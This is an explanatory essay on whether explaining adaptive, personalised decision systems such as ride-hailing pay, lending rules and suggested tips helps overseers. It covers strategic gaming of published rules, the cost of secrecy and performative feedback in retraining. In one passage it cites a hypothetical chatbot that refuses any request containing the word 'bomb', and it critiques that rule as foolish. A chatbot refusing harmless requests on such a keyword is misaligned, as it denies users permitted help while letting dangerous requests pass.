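# Does explaining an adaptive AI system help oversight when it treats each person differently?

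## What there is to explain in a system that keeps learning

Companies and public bodies use machine learning to decide what to pay a driver, which applicant to interview, what price to show a shopper and which post to put at the top of a feed. Some of these systems keep learning after release, using records of how people respond to their decisions to make later ones. Some also come to treat each person differently. A common response to worries about this is to call for companies to explain how their systems decide, so that someone can catch bad decisions. Lawyers have argued for years over whether European data protection law gives people a right to such an explanation. Whether the explanation would help is a separate question that depends on what the company explains and what the listener needs to do with it.

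### A rate card and a computed offer

Minimum pay for ride-hailing drivers in New York, by contrast, follows a simple formula. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Industry Notice #26-03* (2026) sets the minimum that Uber and Lyft must pay from 1 March 2026 at $1.283 per mile plus $0.681 per minute, with a higher mileage rate for wheelchair-accessible vehicles. A trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes therefore earns at least $9.62 plus $20.43, or $30.05. The companies may pay more, but the minimum is the same for any two drivers who make the same trip, and anyone can calculate it by hand or with the commission's online calculator.

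Suppose a company calculates a new offer for each driver and each trip, which the driver sees on a screen and can accept or decline. Uber already does part of this. An older Uber notice, *Upcoming Changes to the Driver App*, promised drivers the exact rates they would earn for every minute and mile. Under "Upfront Fares", which began in some US cities in 2021, Uber no longer posts set rates and creates each fare in real time. The company's pages don't list anything about the individual driver among the factors that determine the fare, so an offer tailored to each driver is a thought experiment at this stage.

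The card and the offer both rely on a *policy*, the function that turns what a system knows about a person and a situation into a decision. The word comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) sets out the standard notation, in which a policy π assigns each state either an action, π(s) = a, or a probability for each possible action, π(a|s). For the New York card, the state is two numbers, miles *m* and minutes *t*, and the policy is 1.283*m* + 0.681*t*. For the computed offer, the state might include traffic, demand and every offer the driver has ever declined, and nobody outside the company could write the function down.

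An *adaptive system* is one whose policy changes based on data about how people responded to its earlier decisions. Official usage is a little wider. Recital 12 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, covers any self-learning that lets a system change while in use, and the OECD includes speech software that adjusts to its user's voice. The feedback loop through people's behaviour is what matters for oversight. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of predictive policing, in which software directs patrols to areas with many recorded arrests, the patrols make more arrests there, and the new records go back into the software.

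*Personalisation* means treating two people differently in the same situation because of what the system has inferred about each. The difficult systems both personalise and adapt, but a system can do one without the other. A shop could retrain a single price list every night and show it to everyone, or it could use a permanently fixed model that takes each customer's profile as input.

A *subject* is a person about whom the system makes decisions, such as a driver, an applicant or a user. An *overseer* is whoever must detect and correct the system's bad behaviour, whether a regulator, a court, a union, an auditor or the developer. One person can be both, as when drivers worked with union organisers and Binns, Stein and Datta to audit Uber's pay in Britain for *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025). Bad behaviour includes more than inaccuracy. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025)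 points out that the human oversight the Act requires extends to fundamental rights. In matters of rights, the overseer may not share the company's idea of a fair result.

### Three things to explain, and one to count

A *decision explanation* is an account of why one person got one decision. The most popular form in machine learning is the counterfactual explanation, which describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the output. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, use the example of an applicant who would have received a loan if their income had been $5,000 higher. Counterfactual explanations are appealing partly because a company can produce them easily, by searching for a small change that flips the model's result without examining its internal workings.

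A *rule explanation* is an account of the policy in force at a given date. The date matters because even a rate card changes, and a driver disputing a July trip needs the July rates. The commission's earlier *Driver Pay Rates* page lists $1.414 per mile and $0.605 per minute up to the end of July 2025, then $1.241 and $0.659 from August. The minimum pay for the 7.5-mile, 30-minute trip was $28.76 in July, $29.08 in August and $30.05 the following March. Because the mileage rate fell while the minute rate rose, the minimum for a fast 20-mile, 25-minute trip dropped by about two dollars in August.

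Rule explanations can also be partial. Uber's *Upfront Fares, explained* lists what goes into a fare under three headings (trip details, real-time demand, historic data) but gives no weights or formula. A driver can learn from it that a busy destination affects the fare, but not whether the effect is ten cents or ten dollars.

Legal scholars have long distinguished between explaining a rule and explaining a decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi's *Why a right to explanation of automated decision-making does not exist* separates "system functionality" from "specific decisions" and notes that a company can explain only the functionality before a decision exists. For example, it can't give the reasons for a particular credit score until there is a score.

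Neither sort of account covers how the policy came to be what it is, or what it will become. A *learning explanation* covers this by describing what the developers train the system to achieve, on which data, and how it updates. Gilbert and colleagues designed the Reward Report for roughly this purpose, and developers are supposed to keep revising it for as long as the system runs. Its six sections include one on "optimization intent", which according to *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) asks for performance metrics and failure modes, and another on the outside bodies to which the system must remain accountable. This information matters because the same model can produce very different conduct. For example, identical traffic models send drivers along different roads depending on whether the operator wants to save time or fuel. Gilbert and colleagues doubt that model cards, the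 short data sheets that developers publish with a trained model, could replace the Reward Report, because they do not record why the designers chose a learning method or what evidence would change their minds.

Reinforcement learning researchers make similar distinctions, though Saulières finds no agreed scheme among them. Milani and colleagues' *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sorts methods by whether they explain a single action, the long-run policy or the learning process, which is close to the division used here. Saulières sorts them by whether they explain the policy, a sequence of actions or a single action, with no separate category for learning.

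Reports of outcomes differ from explanations. *FairFare* (2025), a project that collects trip data for labour organisers, gathered 76,625 rides from 45 drivers and found an average customer charge of $24.71 and average base pay of $13.60, with $2.82 in tips. These figures don't show why a trip paid what it did. They also average over several pricing policies, because the rides run from 2017 to 2024 and Uber does not publish the dates on which its pricing changed. But anyone with the trip records can recalculate the figures without relying on the company's account of itself.

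### Four jobs for an explanation

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes judging an explanation by how much it could improve a particular decision. This is a stricter test than clarity or faithfulness, which people often praise in explanations without saying what the explanations are for. For a given decision, R is the best expected result that a perfectly rational person could reach with a piece of information, and R₀ is the best expected result without it. The value of the information is Δ = R − R₀. If a regulator would open the same investigation whatever an explanation contained, then Δ is zero for that decision, even if the explanation is clear.

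The paper also proves that a perfect reasoner who already sees all the model's inputs and its output gains nothing from an explanation computed from them. Explanations can still help people who reason imperfectly, and an outside overseer seldom sees the inputs. But the paper cites a meta-analysis of 370 studies of people making decisions with AI assistance, in which explanations brought no significant improvement. Those people were using the AI rather than overseeing it, so the finding is only a warning that explanations may not help oversight either.

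*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) gives three aims for explanations to the person affected: to help them understand a decision, contest it, and get a better one next time. An overseer has different needs, mainly to predict the next decision, contest a past one, detect a pattern of harm, and correct the system. It helps to start with the easy case, a system that is fixed and the same for everyone.

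**Prediction** depends mainly on the rule explanation, because a decision explanation supports prediction only for cases close to the one it explains. Wachter and colleagues note that when a company fully discloses a simple model, people can in principle work out a decision and its grounds in advance. Even a rough rule is useful. A driver interviewed in The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022) had averaged about a dollar a mile under the old rates, so he knew that a 20.9-mile trip should bring about $21 and could compare the new offer with that. Researchers call this kind of predictability simulatability, which *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) defines as how well people can predict a model's outputs from its explanations. A predictive explanation need not describe a good policy. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes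 a hypothetical chatbot that refuses requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb". An auditor who knows this foolish rule can tell which harmless requests the chatbot will refuse and which dangerous ones it will let through.

**Contesting** a past decision requires a decision explanation and enough of the rule to show what should have happened. A New York driver who received $27 for the 7.5-mile trip has a claim for $3.05 and can prove it on one sheet of paper. The proof is harder when the policy is opaque. Huang and Grote define contestability as the provision of information that a subject can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. The information must be enough to justify a review, but not necessarily to win it. They discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose rejections after personality tests led to a discrimination lawsuit. Behm needed to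 show that a better test score would have brought him an interview, that his disorder had lowered his score, and that the disorder had no bearing on the work. An explanation of the model could not have supplied the last two. Advice on how to score better next time, which researchers call recourse, would not have helped him contest the rejections, because it takes the decision as sound.

**Detecting a pattern** means finding out how a system treats many people. Explaining the rule is enough if the rule itself is objectionable, for instance if it docks points for age. Huang and Grote warn that showing one applicant would have succeeded as a member of another group does not prove discrimination against the applicant's group as a whole. A single case still reveals a lot in a fixed and uniform system, because the same inputs always give the same output. Whatever led to one applicant's rejection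 would lead to the rejection of every other applicant with the same file. Outcome reports are needed to find out how many such files there are.

A learning explanation is useful for correcting a system. The rate card doesn't need one, because the commission can print a new number. But a trained model may have been given the wrong goal. Huang and Grote describe a health-care system that used patients' costs as a proxy for their medical needs, although costs may be a poor measure of need. Each decision explanation could accurately show that a patient got a low score because their record pointed to low future costs. A reader could go through thousands of these explanations without learning that the developers had picked the wrong target. Once an overseer knows the target, the developers can choose a better one and retrain the model. If the system doesn't change after that, the correction is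 complete.

### Three assumptions

In the easy case, each job has an explanation that suits it, with some help from outcome data. This depends on three assumptions, and adaptive, personalised systems violate all of them.

A rule explanation predicts decisions about people as they are when they hear it, on the assumption that they will not react. But people who know or guess what a system rewards may change what they do, and the system then makes decisions about people who differ from those it learned about. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) lists this adaptation by users as one reason the evidence for approving an AI system becomes less reliable over time. People can adapt even when no one has published a rule. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of Los Gatos, California, where navigation apps recommended a shortcut through suburban streets and the drivers who took it filled it with traffic.

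*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) studies what happens when a model's rule changes, so that a new version gives output *y* for an input that used to give *z* and even expert users cannot say why. Their trust in the system is based on experience with a version that no longer exists. Announcing every update would overwhelm users with notices, announcing none would leave them relying on outdated knowledge, and banning updates would leave the model behind as the world changes. For an overseer, an explanation of the rule may be out of date by the time anyone acts on it, and a correction may not survive the next round of training.

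When a system treats each person differently, one person's case may reveal little about another's. Readers of a printed newspaper all see the same advertisements, but two readers of its website may not. Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues argue in *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting* that complaints about advertising have mostly come from bystanders, such as a teacher who spots an advertisement that preys on teenagers' worries about their bodies. If only teenagers are shown the advertisement, the teacher never sees it. Similarly, a driver who knows exactly why she got $14 for a trip learns little about another driver's pay if the system models him differently.

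These assumptions fail for different reasons, and the following sections cover them one at a time, starting with what people do when they learn the rule.

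## What people do when they are told the rule

Strategic classification is the study of decision rules when people change their features, the facts a system records about them, to get a better decision. The field takes its name from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), which begins with school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so an admissions office might want to count the books. But books are cheap, and parents who know about the count can fill an attic with books that nobody will read. The count then becomes a much worse predictor of how well a child will do. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.

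### A cut-off of 600 points

Hardt and colleagues describe a game between Jury, the decision-maker, and Contestant, who stands for the people Jury will judge. Jury moves first by publishing a rule, *f*. A person with features *x* reads the rule and may change *x* to *y*, at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*) that Jury already knows. Jury then applies the rule to the changed features, and it succeeds if *f*(*y*) matches the truth about the original person, *h*(*x*). Because Jury commits to a rule before anyone responds, it can predict the responses and choose the rule with them in mind.

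People in this game change their behavior only if the change wins them acceptance and costs less than acceptance is worth. Suppose a lender accepts anyone with a score of at least 600, and 600 is the true score at which people become likely to repay. Acceptance is worth 1 to each applicant, and each extra point costs 0.025 to fake, perhaps by opening credit cards just to raise the score. Faking 40 points costs exactly 1, so everyone with a true score between 560 and 600 fakes the difference. The lender therefore accepts many borrowers with scores of exactly 600 who are unlikely to repay.

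A lender that expects this raises the cut-off to 640. An applicant with a true score of 590 would now have to spend 1.25 to gain something worth 1, so she buys no points and the lender rejects her. An applicant at 610 spends 0.75 on 30 fake points and gets the loan. An applicant at 650 spends nothing. The lender's decisions are as accurate as they would be if nobody could fake points, but sound borrowers between 600 and 640 now have to pay for fake points to get a loan.

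The published rule has also become harder to interpret. A regulator who saw a cut-off of 640 might conclude that the lender was turning away people it knew to be creditworthy. From last year's scores, the regulator would also predict that everyone between 600 and 640 will be rejected, when all of them will get loans. To interpret the cut-off correctly, the regulator has to know how hard it is for applicants to fake a point.

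The repair works this well only because faking a point costs every applicant the same. If it costs the applicant at 610 twice as much, she can add only 20 points and the lender wrongly rejects her. If it costs the applicant at 590 only 0.01, he can add 100 points and get a loan he shouldn't have. The lender can't correct both mistakes with a single cut-off.

Even a firm that knows all the costs may be unable to compute the best rule to publish. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for "separable" costs, where the cost of a change depends on one value for the starting point and another for the end point, as it does with the books. For costs in general, they prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a fast way to do it. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) treats strategic classification as one case of prediction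 that changes the population it predicts. It shows that even finding a rule that is merely better than its close neighbours takes more than polynomial time, unless the complexity classes P and PLS are the same.

### The argument for secrecy

In the lending example, perfect secrecy works better than any public rule. If the lender kept the 600 cut-off secret and nobody changed anything, it would make no mistakes and no sound borrower would pay for fake points. If it published a cut-off of 640, its decisions would be equally accurate at best, and sound borrowers would have to pay for those points. Secrecy also lets a firm use informative features, like the number of books, that would become less informative if people knew about them.

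The harm from gaming can be large. In a Colombian case cited by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, local officials learned the formula that determined eligibility for a social programme. Camacho and Conover (2011) found that the resulting manipulation was equivalent to 7% of the country's health and social security budget. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, think firms are justified in keeping far fewer secrets than they claim, but they accept that gaming wastes people's effort and forces decision-makers either to screen further or to make worse decisions.

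All this assumes that people who don't know the rule won't change their behavior in response to it. Hardt and colleagues doubt this, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from results. In Germany, campaigners collected credit records from volunteers to reconstruct the secret formula of the credit-scoring company Schufa. According to a 2015 Bloomberg report, a fraudster in Africa worked out a mobile lender's approval rule, which ordinary customers didn't know. He used 30 SIM cards to generate phone records, studied for several months which ones won approval, and took $30,000 in one day.

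### Guessing at a hidden rule

Ordinary customers also guess. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study a firm that picks a rule designed to withstand gaming and then hides it. Applicants see some other people's features and results, infer a rule *f̂* from them, and change their own features to satisfy *f̂*. The "price of opacity" is the firm's error rate when people respond to their guess, minus its error rate when they respond to the real rule:

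err(*f*, *f̂*) − err(*f*, *f*)

If this is positive, the firm would have made fewer mistakes by publishing.

Even a close guess at an unannounced cut-off can do a lot of damage. Suppose the lender keeps its 640 cut-off secret and applicants estimate that it is about 630. Those with true scores between 600 and 630 fake a score of 630, and those between 630 and 640 think they have already passed. The lender rejects them all, although it would have accepted them all under a published rule. A ten-point error therefore denies loans to sound borrowers across a 40-point range. Guessing too high does less harm. If applicants believe the cut-off is 650, only those between 600 and 610 give up, while some who already have 640 pay for points they don't need.

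Ghalme and colleagues prove that this one-sidedness is general. Whenever hiding the rule changes someone's result, it turns an acceptance into a rejection. That can help the firm if the person was unqualified, so the price of opacity is sometimes negative. But the published rule would have wrongly accepted every unqualified person whose result changes, so there can't be more of them than the published rule makes errors. If the total number of people whose results change is more than twice that number of errors, the price of opacity must be positive.

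A simulation used 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending website, to estimate how much accuracy a firm might lose in practice by hiding its rule. It modeled how applicants would change six features, including their use of credit cards and the number of credit inquiries. When applicants had seen only a few examples, hiding the rule lowered the firm's accuracy by about 9 percentage points. When each had seen 4,096 examples, the loss was still about 4 points. With few examples, the hidden rule rejected roughly half of the qualified applicants whom the published rule would have accepted.

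Prosper's data also record who knows whom, so the simulation could let people learn from their contacts. One applicant would have got a loan on her true features, but nearly all her contacts had been refused. This misled her about the rule, so she changed her features and was refused. Another needed only a small change to get a loan but had too few contacts to discover it. Keeping the rule secret therefore gives well-connected people an advantage, regardless of their ability to repay.

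These results count against one kind of secrecy, in which a firm raises its cut-off to allow for gaming and then hides it. A lender that hides an ordinary cut-off of 600 from applicants who really do nothing in response may well benefit from secrecy. The study also simulated its applicants and treated Prosper's own risk score as the truth about them.

Publishing a rule can improve its predictions. Cofone and Strandburg cite Wang and colleagues' *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (*Management Science*, 2022) for the finding that a transparent algorithm may predict better than a secret one despite gaming, even when gaming takes little effort. This is because how people respond to a rule can itself be informative. If the people a lender wants find it easiest to raise their scores, a raised score is a good sign, but the lender sees it only if people know what to raise. By the same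 reasoning, if the worst borrowers are the best at faking, the lender is better off keeping the rule secret.

### An experiment in Kenya

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested both kinds of rule with an app they gave to 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. They modelled it on the apps that Kenyan lenders use to score borrowers from their phone records. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid people according to what it inferred about them, such as their income or intelligence.

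The researchers first measured how readily people change their behaviour when paid to. In some weeks they paid for a single activity, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, and recorded how much more of it people did. People changed their texting more readily than their calling, and their outgoing messages more readily than their incoming ones. In later weeks, participants received a challenge, such as earning up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they had a high income. The researchers randomly chose which participants could see the payment formula. Björkegren and colleagues' online appendix (2026) gives an example of what the informed group saw: 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 evening texts sent or received, plus 5 for every 10 calls made. This group also had sliders for calculating what they would earn.

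The experiment compared two kinds of rule. A standard rule used whichever behaviours best predicted the trait in ordinary weeks. A "strategy-robust" rule also accounted for how hard each behaviour was to fake. In the researchers' model, people change a behaviour by an amount equal to the reward per unit divided by a parameter for how hard the behaviour is to change. For texts, that parameter was 0.035. The standard rule for income deducted 0.395 cents per text sent, so the model implies that a typical participant would send about 11 fewer texts a week. The robust rule deducted 0.107 cents, which implies about three fewer.

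The researchers judged each rule by the typical gap between what it paid people and what it would have paid with accurate information about them. Averaged over all the traits, the gaps were as follows.

| | Formula hidden | Formula shown |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Showing people the standard rule raised its error by 23%. If a firm switched to the robust rule when it published, its error would be only 9.3% higher than with the standard rule kept hidden. Compared with the robust rule kept hidden, which is arguably the fairer comparison, the rise is about 11%. When both rules were public, the robust rule's advantage was statistically significant across all the traits together, but not for income alone.

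When people could see the formula, 75% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction it rewarded. People who couldn't see it also changed their behaviour, but 61% of those estimated changes went against what the formula rewarded. Many of the individual estimates are imprecise, but they are consistent with people trying to follow a hidden rule and guessing wrong.

Keeping the rule secret therefore gave more accurate results in Kenya, but the experiment's conditions favoured secrecy. Each challenge lasted less than a week, so participants could not spend months decoding the rule the way the man with the SIM cards did. Nobody who had seen the formula for a trait later faced the hidden version for the same trait. The rules were also simple, with at most three behaviours each, and phone use predicted income only weakly to begin with.

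The researchers' method may be more useful to an overseer than their percentages. If a firm refuses to publish its rule because people would game it, the researchers' model can estimate how much disclosure would raise the rule's error. The estimate relies on the measured costs of changing each behaviour, and nobody has to disclose the rule to produce it. Using cost estimates finalised after the experiment, the researchers calculated that disclosure would raise the robust rule's error by 9.8%, which was very close to the actual increase. The model was much less accurate for the standard rule, predicting an error of $7.78 when the actual error was $4.64. A regulator could reasonably ask for such an estimate but should not accept an alarming one without a trial.

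The regulator could also ask to see the rule in confidence. The fear of gaming is a reason to keep the rule from the people it is applied to, but not from a regulator. Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure should vary with the audience for this reason, and that firms can use the threat of gaming as cover for bias or poor design. They suggest using patterns of error across groups, which are safe to publish, to trigger demands for further disclosure. Confidential disclosure helps less when the overseers are also subject to the rule, like the drivers who helped to audit Uber's pay, because a union that shares the formula with its members gives it to people who could game it.

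### Aiming at last year's rule

Firms sometimes compromise by revealing old rules but not the current one, as universities do when they publish cut-off scores from previous years. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, ask whether this benefits a decision-maker who is still learning.

In their model, people arrive one at a time. Each round, the decision-maker chooses a rule, a person changes her features to something within her reach, and the decision-maker sees only the changed features. It then decides, learns whether the person was truly qualified, and can adjust the rule for the next arrival. It aims to make as few total mistakes as possible.

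People respond to the current rule if they can see it, and otherwise to a weighted average of past rules. The most recent past rule has weight 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on, with each weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and represents how long people remember. When γ is near 0, they respond almost entirely to the last rule, and when it is near 1, they give every past rule about the same weight.

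The results are bounds on the number of mistakes in the worst case. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they are:

- **Current rule revealed:** *k*ₒᵤₜ × *d*
- **Current rule hidden:** at most *k*ₒᵤₜ × *d* × *k*ᵢₙ × 1/(1 − γ)

Here *d*, the Littlestone dimension, is the number of mistakes that even the best deterministic learner might have to make while learning the right rule if nobody changed their features. The factor *k*ₒᵤₜ is the largest number of feature profiles that any one person can reach. Both bounds include *d* and *k*ₒᵤₜ, but the other two factors appear only when the rule is hidden.

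*k*ᵢₙ is the largest number of different starting profiles from which people can end up looking the same. It matters because the decision-maker learns less from its mistakes when people have to guess the rule. For example, say three types of applicant can all adopt the same profile, but only one type is creditworthy. A lender that doesn't yet know which type to accept announces that it will reject all three. Nothing the applicants do would help, so they don't change. When the lender finds that it has wrongly rejected someone, it can see which type she was and correct the rule. If the rule is hidden, she may adopt the shared profile, wrongly hoping it will help. The lender then learns that it rejected a good borrower, but not which of the three types she was.

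This factor appears even when the rule is published if people with no chance of acceptance change their features anyway. Earlier work had assumed that they don't, and Shao and colleagues show how much depended on that assumption.

The factor 1/(1 − γ) arises because people are slow to forget old rules. Suppose the lender has been accepting applicants who close a credit card, then discovers it should accept those who pay down a balance instead. Applicants who see the new rule respond at once. Those who rely on the average keep closing cards until the new rule outweighs the old one. If the old rule had been in force for a long time, this takes seven rounds when γ is 0.9 and 69 when γ is 0.99. Until then, the lender misjudges applicants even though it is using the right rule, because they are still responding to the old one.

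With γ at 0.9 and *k*ᵢₙ at 5, the guarantee for the hidden case is 50 times weaker than for the revealed case, but a real firm wouldn't necessarily make 50 times as many mistakes. Shao and colleagues prove that each factor is unavoidable in some situations. They don't prove that both apply in full at once. If there are only a few candidate rules, a cautious method can also limit the mistakes to roughly the number of candidates. It accepts anyone whom at least one remaining rule would accept, and discards rules as they prove wrong.

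The bounds also depend on some strong assumptions. One is that the decision-maker's method is deterministic, so someone who knew its history could predict its next rule. The effect of adding randomness is an open question. Another is that some rule would classify everybody correctly once they had responded to it, though few lenders or employers have such a rule. The bounds also assume that people know every past rule exactly, so the model describes late publication better than real secrecy. It is therefore most relevant to regulators who might let a firm publish its rules a year late to discourage gaming. People would then have a precise explanation of an outdated rule, and acting on it could make the current rule less accurate.

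### When the response is an improvement

In all these models, the truth about a person stays fixed while her features change. Exams are a familiar exception, because students who know what is on the syllabus may study it and raise both their marks and their knowledge. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2020) adds this possibility to the theory by letting people use effort to change the truth. *Gaming* changes only the prediction, while *improvement* also changes the truth.

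Whether an explanation encourages improvement or gaming depends partly on their relative cost. In the lender example, if applicants could raise their real creditworthiness for 0.02 a point, while a fake point still cost 0.025, improving would be the less costly way to pass. If the lender then published the 600 cut-off, everyone between 550 and 600 would become a sound borrower, and it could safely lend to them all. But if it mistook their effort for gaming and raised the cut-off to 640, those between 550 and 590 would find the target out of reach and not try, so the precaution against faking would prevent them from becoming good borrowers. If the two costs were reversed, applicants would fake and the higher cut-off would be justified.

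The features alone don't show whether an applicant has improved or only raised their score, since a score of 600 looks the same either way. Miller, Milli and Hardt argue in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2020) that to design a rule that rewards improvement, a firm has to know whether changing a feature changes the outcome. A model trained to find correlations doesn't provide that information. For example, having many books at home may correlate with good marks even if buying more wouldn't improve them. Recourse can go wrong in the same way if the change it recommends raises the score without improving the outcome.

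Cofone and Strandburg define gaming differently. They count behaviour as gaming only if it is socially undesirable and earns people a result they don't deserve, so someone who works around an unjust rejection isn't gaming. On their definition, the applicant with a true score of 610 who fakes her way to 640 has done nothing wrong, since she deserved the loan, though she has still wasted 0.75. An overseer who hears that publishing the rule would lead to gaming should therefore ask what people would do, and whether it would get them anything they weren't entitled to.

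### One rule for everybody

In each of these studies, the decision-maker applies the same rule to everyone it judges in a given round or challenge. Hardt and colleagues' Jury publishes a single *f*. Shao and colleagues' decision-maker may change its rule after every arrival, but the rule doesn't depend on who arrives next. In Kenya, the researchers varied their formulas by lottery, not according to what they had learned about each person.

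The results for hidden rules depend on everyone facing the same rule. Prosper's applicants could learn from their contacts because the same rule applied to all of them, and the price of opacity fell as they saw more examples. Suppose instead that the lender set a cut-off of 620 for one applicant and 660 for her neighbour, based on what it had inferred about each. The neighbour's result would mislead her about her own cut-off, and seeing thousands of other people's results might not correct the error. The lender would also find it harder to publish the rule, because no single cut-off would apply to both applicants.

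## How the rule changes once people act on it

The lender with the 600-point cut-off worked out in advance how applicants would respond. A simpler and more common approach is to release a model, collect new data, and periodically retrain the model on it. If people have responded to the old model, the new data will partly reflect its influence, and so will the retrained model.

*Performative prediction* is prediction that changes the population it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues formalized it in *Performative Prediction* (2020). As *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) points out, their theory relies on people's data shifting smoothly as the model changes. Unlike the models of strategic classification, it leaves out what people want and how hard it is for them to change.

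The theory therefore also covers cases where nobody is trying to get a better decision. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two examples from hospitals. A model's prediction that a patient will probably die can be self-fulfilling, because doctors may switch from life-saving treatment to supportive care, and the patient then dies. A prediction that a discharged patient will soon be back can be self-defeating, because the hospital may arrange follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. A model retrained on records of these cases could learn that very sick patients can't be saved and that fragile patients don't need follow-up care.

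### A suggested tip

Suppose a ride-hailing app suggests a tip at the end of each trip. The company wants the suggestion to match what customers give, so every month it sets the suggestion, θ percent of the fare, to the previous month's average tip. But the suggestion also affects what they give. When the app suggests nothing, customers tip 10% of the fare on average, and each percentage point in the suggestion adds half a point to that average. The average tip is therefore 10 + 0.5θ percent of the fare.

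The company starts with θ at 0 and sees an average tip of 10%. It retrains and suggests 10%, which lifts the average to 15%. It then suggests 15% and sees 17.5%. Both figures keep rising towards 20%, where the suggestion equals the average and further retraining changes nothing.

If each percentage point in the suggested tip added 1.2 points to the average tip, the suggestions would run 10%, 22%, 36.4%, 53.7% and so on, with each increase larger than the last. Nothing in the retraining procedure would stop the climb, though real customers would eventually resist and respond less to the suggestions.

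In Perdomo and colleagues' notation, a *distribution map* D(θ) gives the distribution of data that appears once a company uses model θ. Here it is the range of tips that customers leave when the screen suggests θ. The *performative risk* of a model is its average error on the data that it brings about itself:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*z*; θ)], with *z* drawn from D(θ)

The loss ℓ(*z*; θ) is the model's error on one data point *z*, and E is the average. Here θ appears twice because changing the model changes both its predictions and the data. Ordinary machine learning treats the data as fixed, so changing θ changes only the predictions.

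A model is *stable* if, on the data it produces, no other model would do better. It is *optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk, with each model judged on the data it would produce. In the tip example, a 20% suggestion is both stable and optimal, as long as the company measures squared error and the suggestion doesn't affect how widely tips vary. In other cases, the stable and optimal models often differ.

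### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if the response to the model is weak enough. The condition is

ε < γ/β

where ε is the sensitivity of the data, meaning the furthest they can shift for each unit of change in the model. The other two numbers describe the loss. γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point, and a sharper curve holds the retrained model more firmly in place. β measures how hard a change in the data can push on the model. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by εβ/γ or less.

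For squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that ε is below 1. In the tip example, ε is the slope. With a slope of 0.5, the distance to 20% halves each month, and more than nine-tenths of it is closed after four months. With a slope of 0.9, closing that much takes 22 months. With a slope of 1.2, the condition fails. The theorem needs this condition, because the paper also constructs cases with ε at or above γ/β in which retraining never settles.

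If people's response changes abruptly at some threshold in the prediction, there may be no stable model. In another of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half, and 1 whenever it is lower. Retraining then makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 indefinitely. A traffic app could behave like this if every driver avoided any road it marked as busy. The road would empty, the next update would mark it as clear, and it would fill up again. An explanation of the app's current rule would be wrong after one update and right again after the next.

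Companies usually don't know ε, but Perdomo and colleagues' simulation of credit scoring links it to the difficulty of changing features. People in the simulation shift each feature by ε times the weight the model gives it. This is the same kind of formula as in the Kenyan phone experiment, with 1/ε as the measure of how hard a feature is to change. Retraining is therefore less likely to settle when features are easy to fake.

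### An explanation from the first month

Suppose the company publishes a rule explanation after its first retraining, saying that it suggests a 10% tip because customers tip 10% on average. The reason stops being true as soon as the screen shows 10%, since that raises the average to 15%. After a few more months the stated suggestion is wrong too, and a customer with a $30 fare who expects a suggestion of $3 will see one of nearly $6.

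Once retraining no longer changes the suggested tip, the company can truthfully say that it suggests 20% because customers tip 20%. A regulator could check this against every tip on record, find no error, and might then conclude that the app follows customers' habits, even though customers would tip half as much if the screen suggested nothing.

A learning explanation would have stayed true for longer, because the company sets the suggestion to the previous month's average every month. Anyone who also knows that each point in the suggestion adds half a point to tips can work out that the process will end at 20%. This response is easy to estimate from the early months, when suggestions of 0% and 10% brought average tips of 10% and 15%. After that the suggestion barely moves, so new records contain almost no information about how customers respond to it. An overseer who arrives late needs the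 early records, with the dates on which the suggestion changed, or a new experiment.

### Learning and steering

Perdomo and colleagues show that a stable model need not be optimal, using the example of a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. The same arithmetic can describe a lender with two equally large groups of borrowers, one stronger than the other. The lender predicts that a share ½ + θ of the strong group and ½ − θ of the weak group will repay. It offers better interest rates to people it expects to repay, which makes them more likely to do so. In this example, the strong group's true repayment rate is 0.7 + 0.2θ and the weak group's is 0.3 − 0.2θ.

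Retraining settles at θ = 0.25. The lender then correctly predicts that 75% of strong borrowers and 25% of weak ones will repay. Its average squared error is 0.1875, due entirely to uncertainty about individual borrowers.

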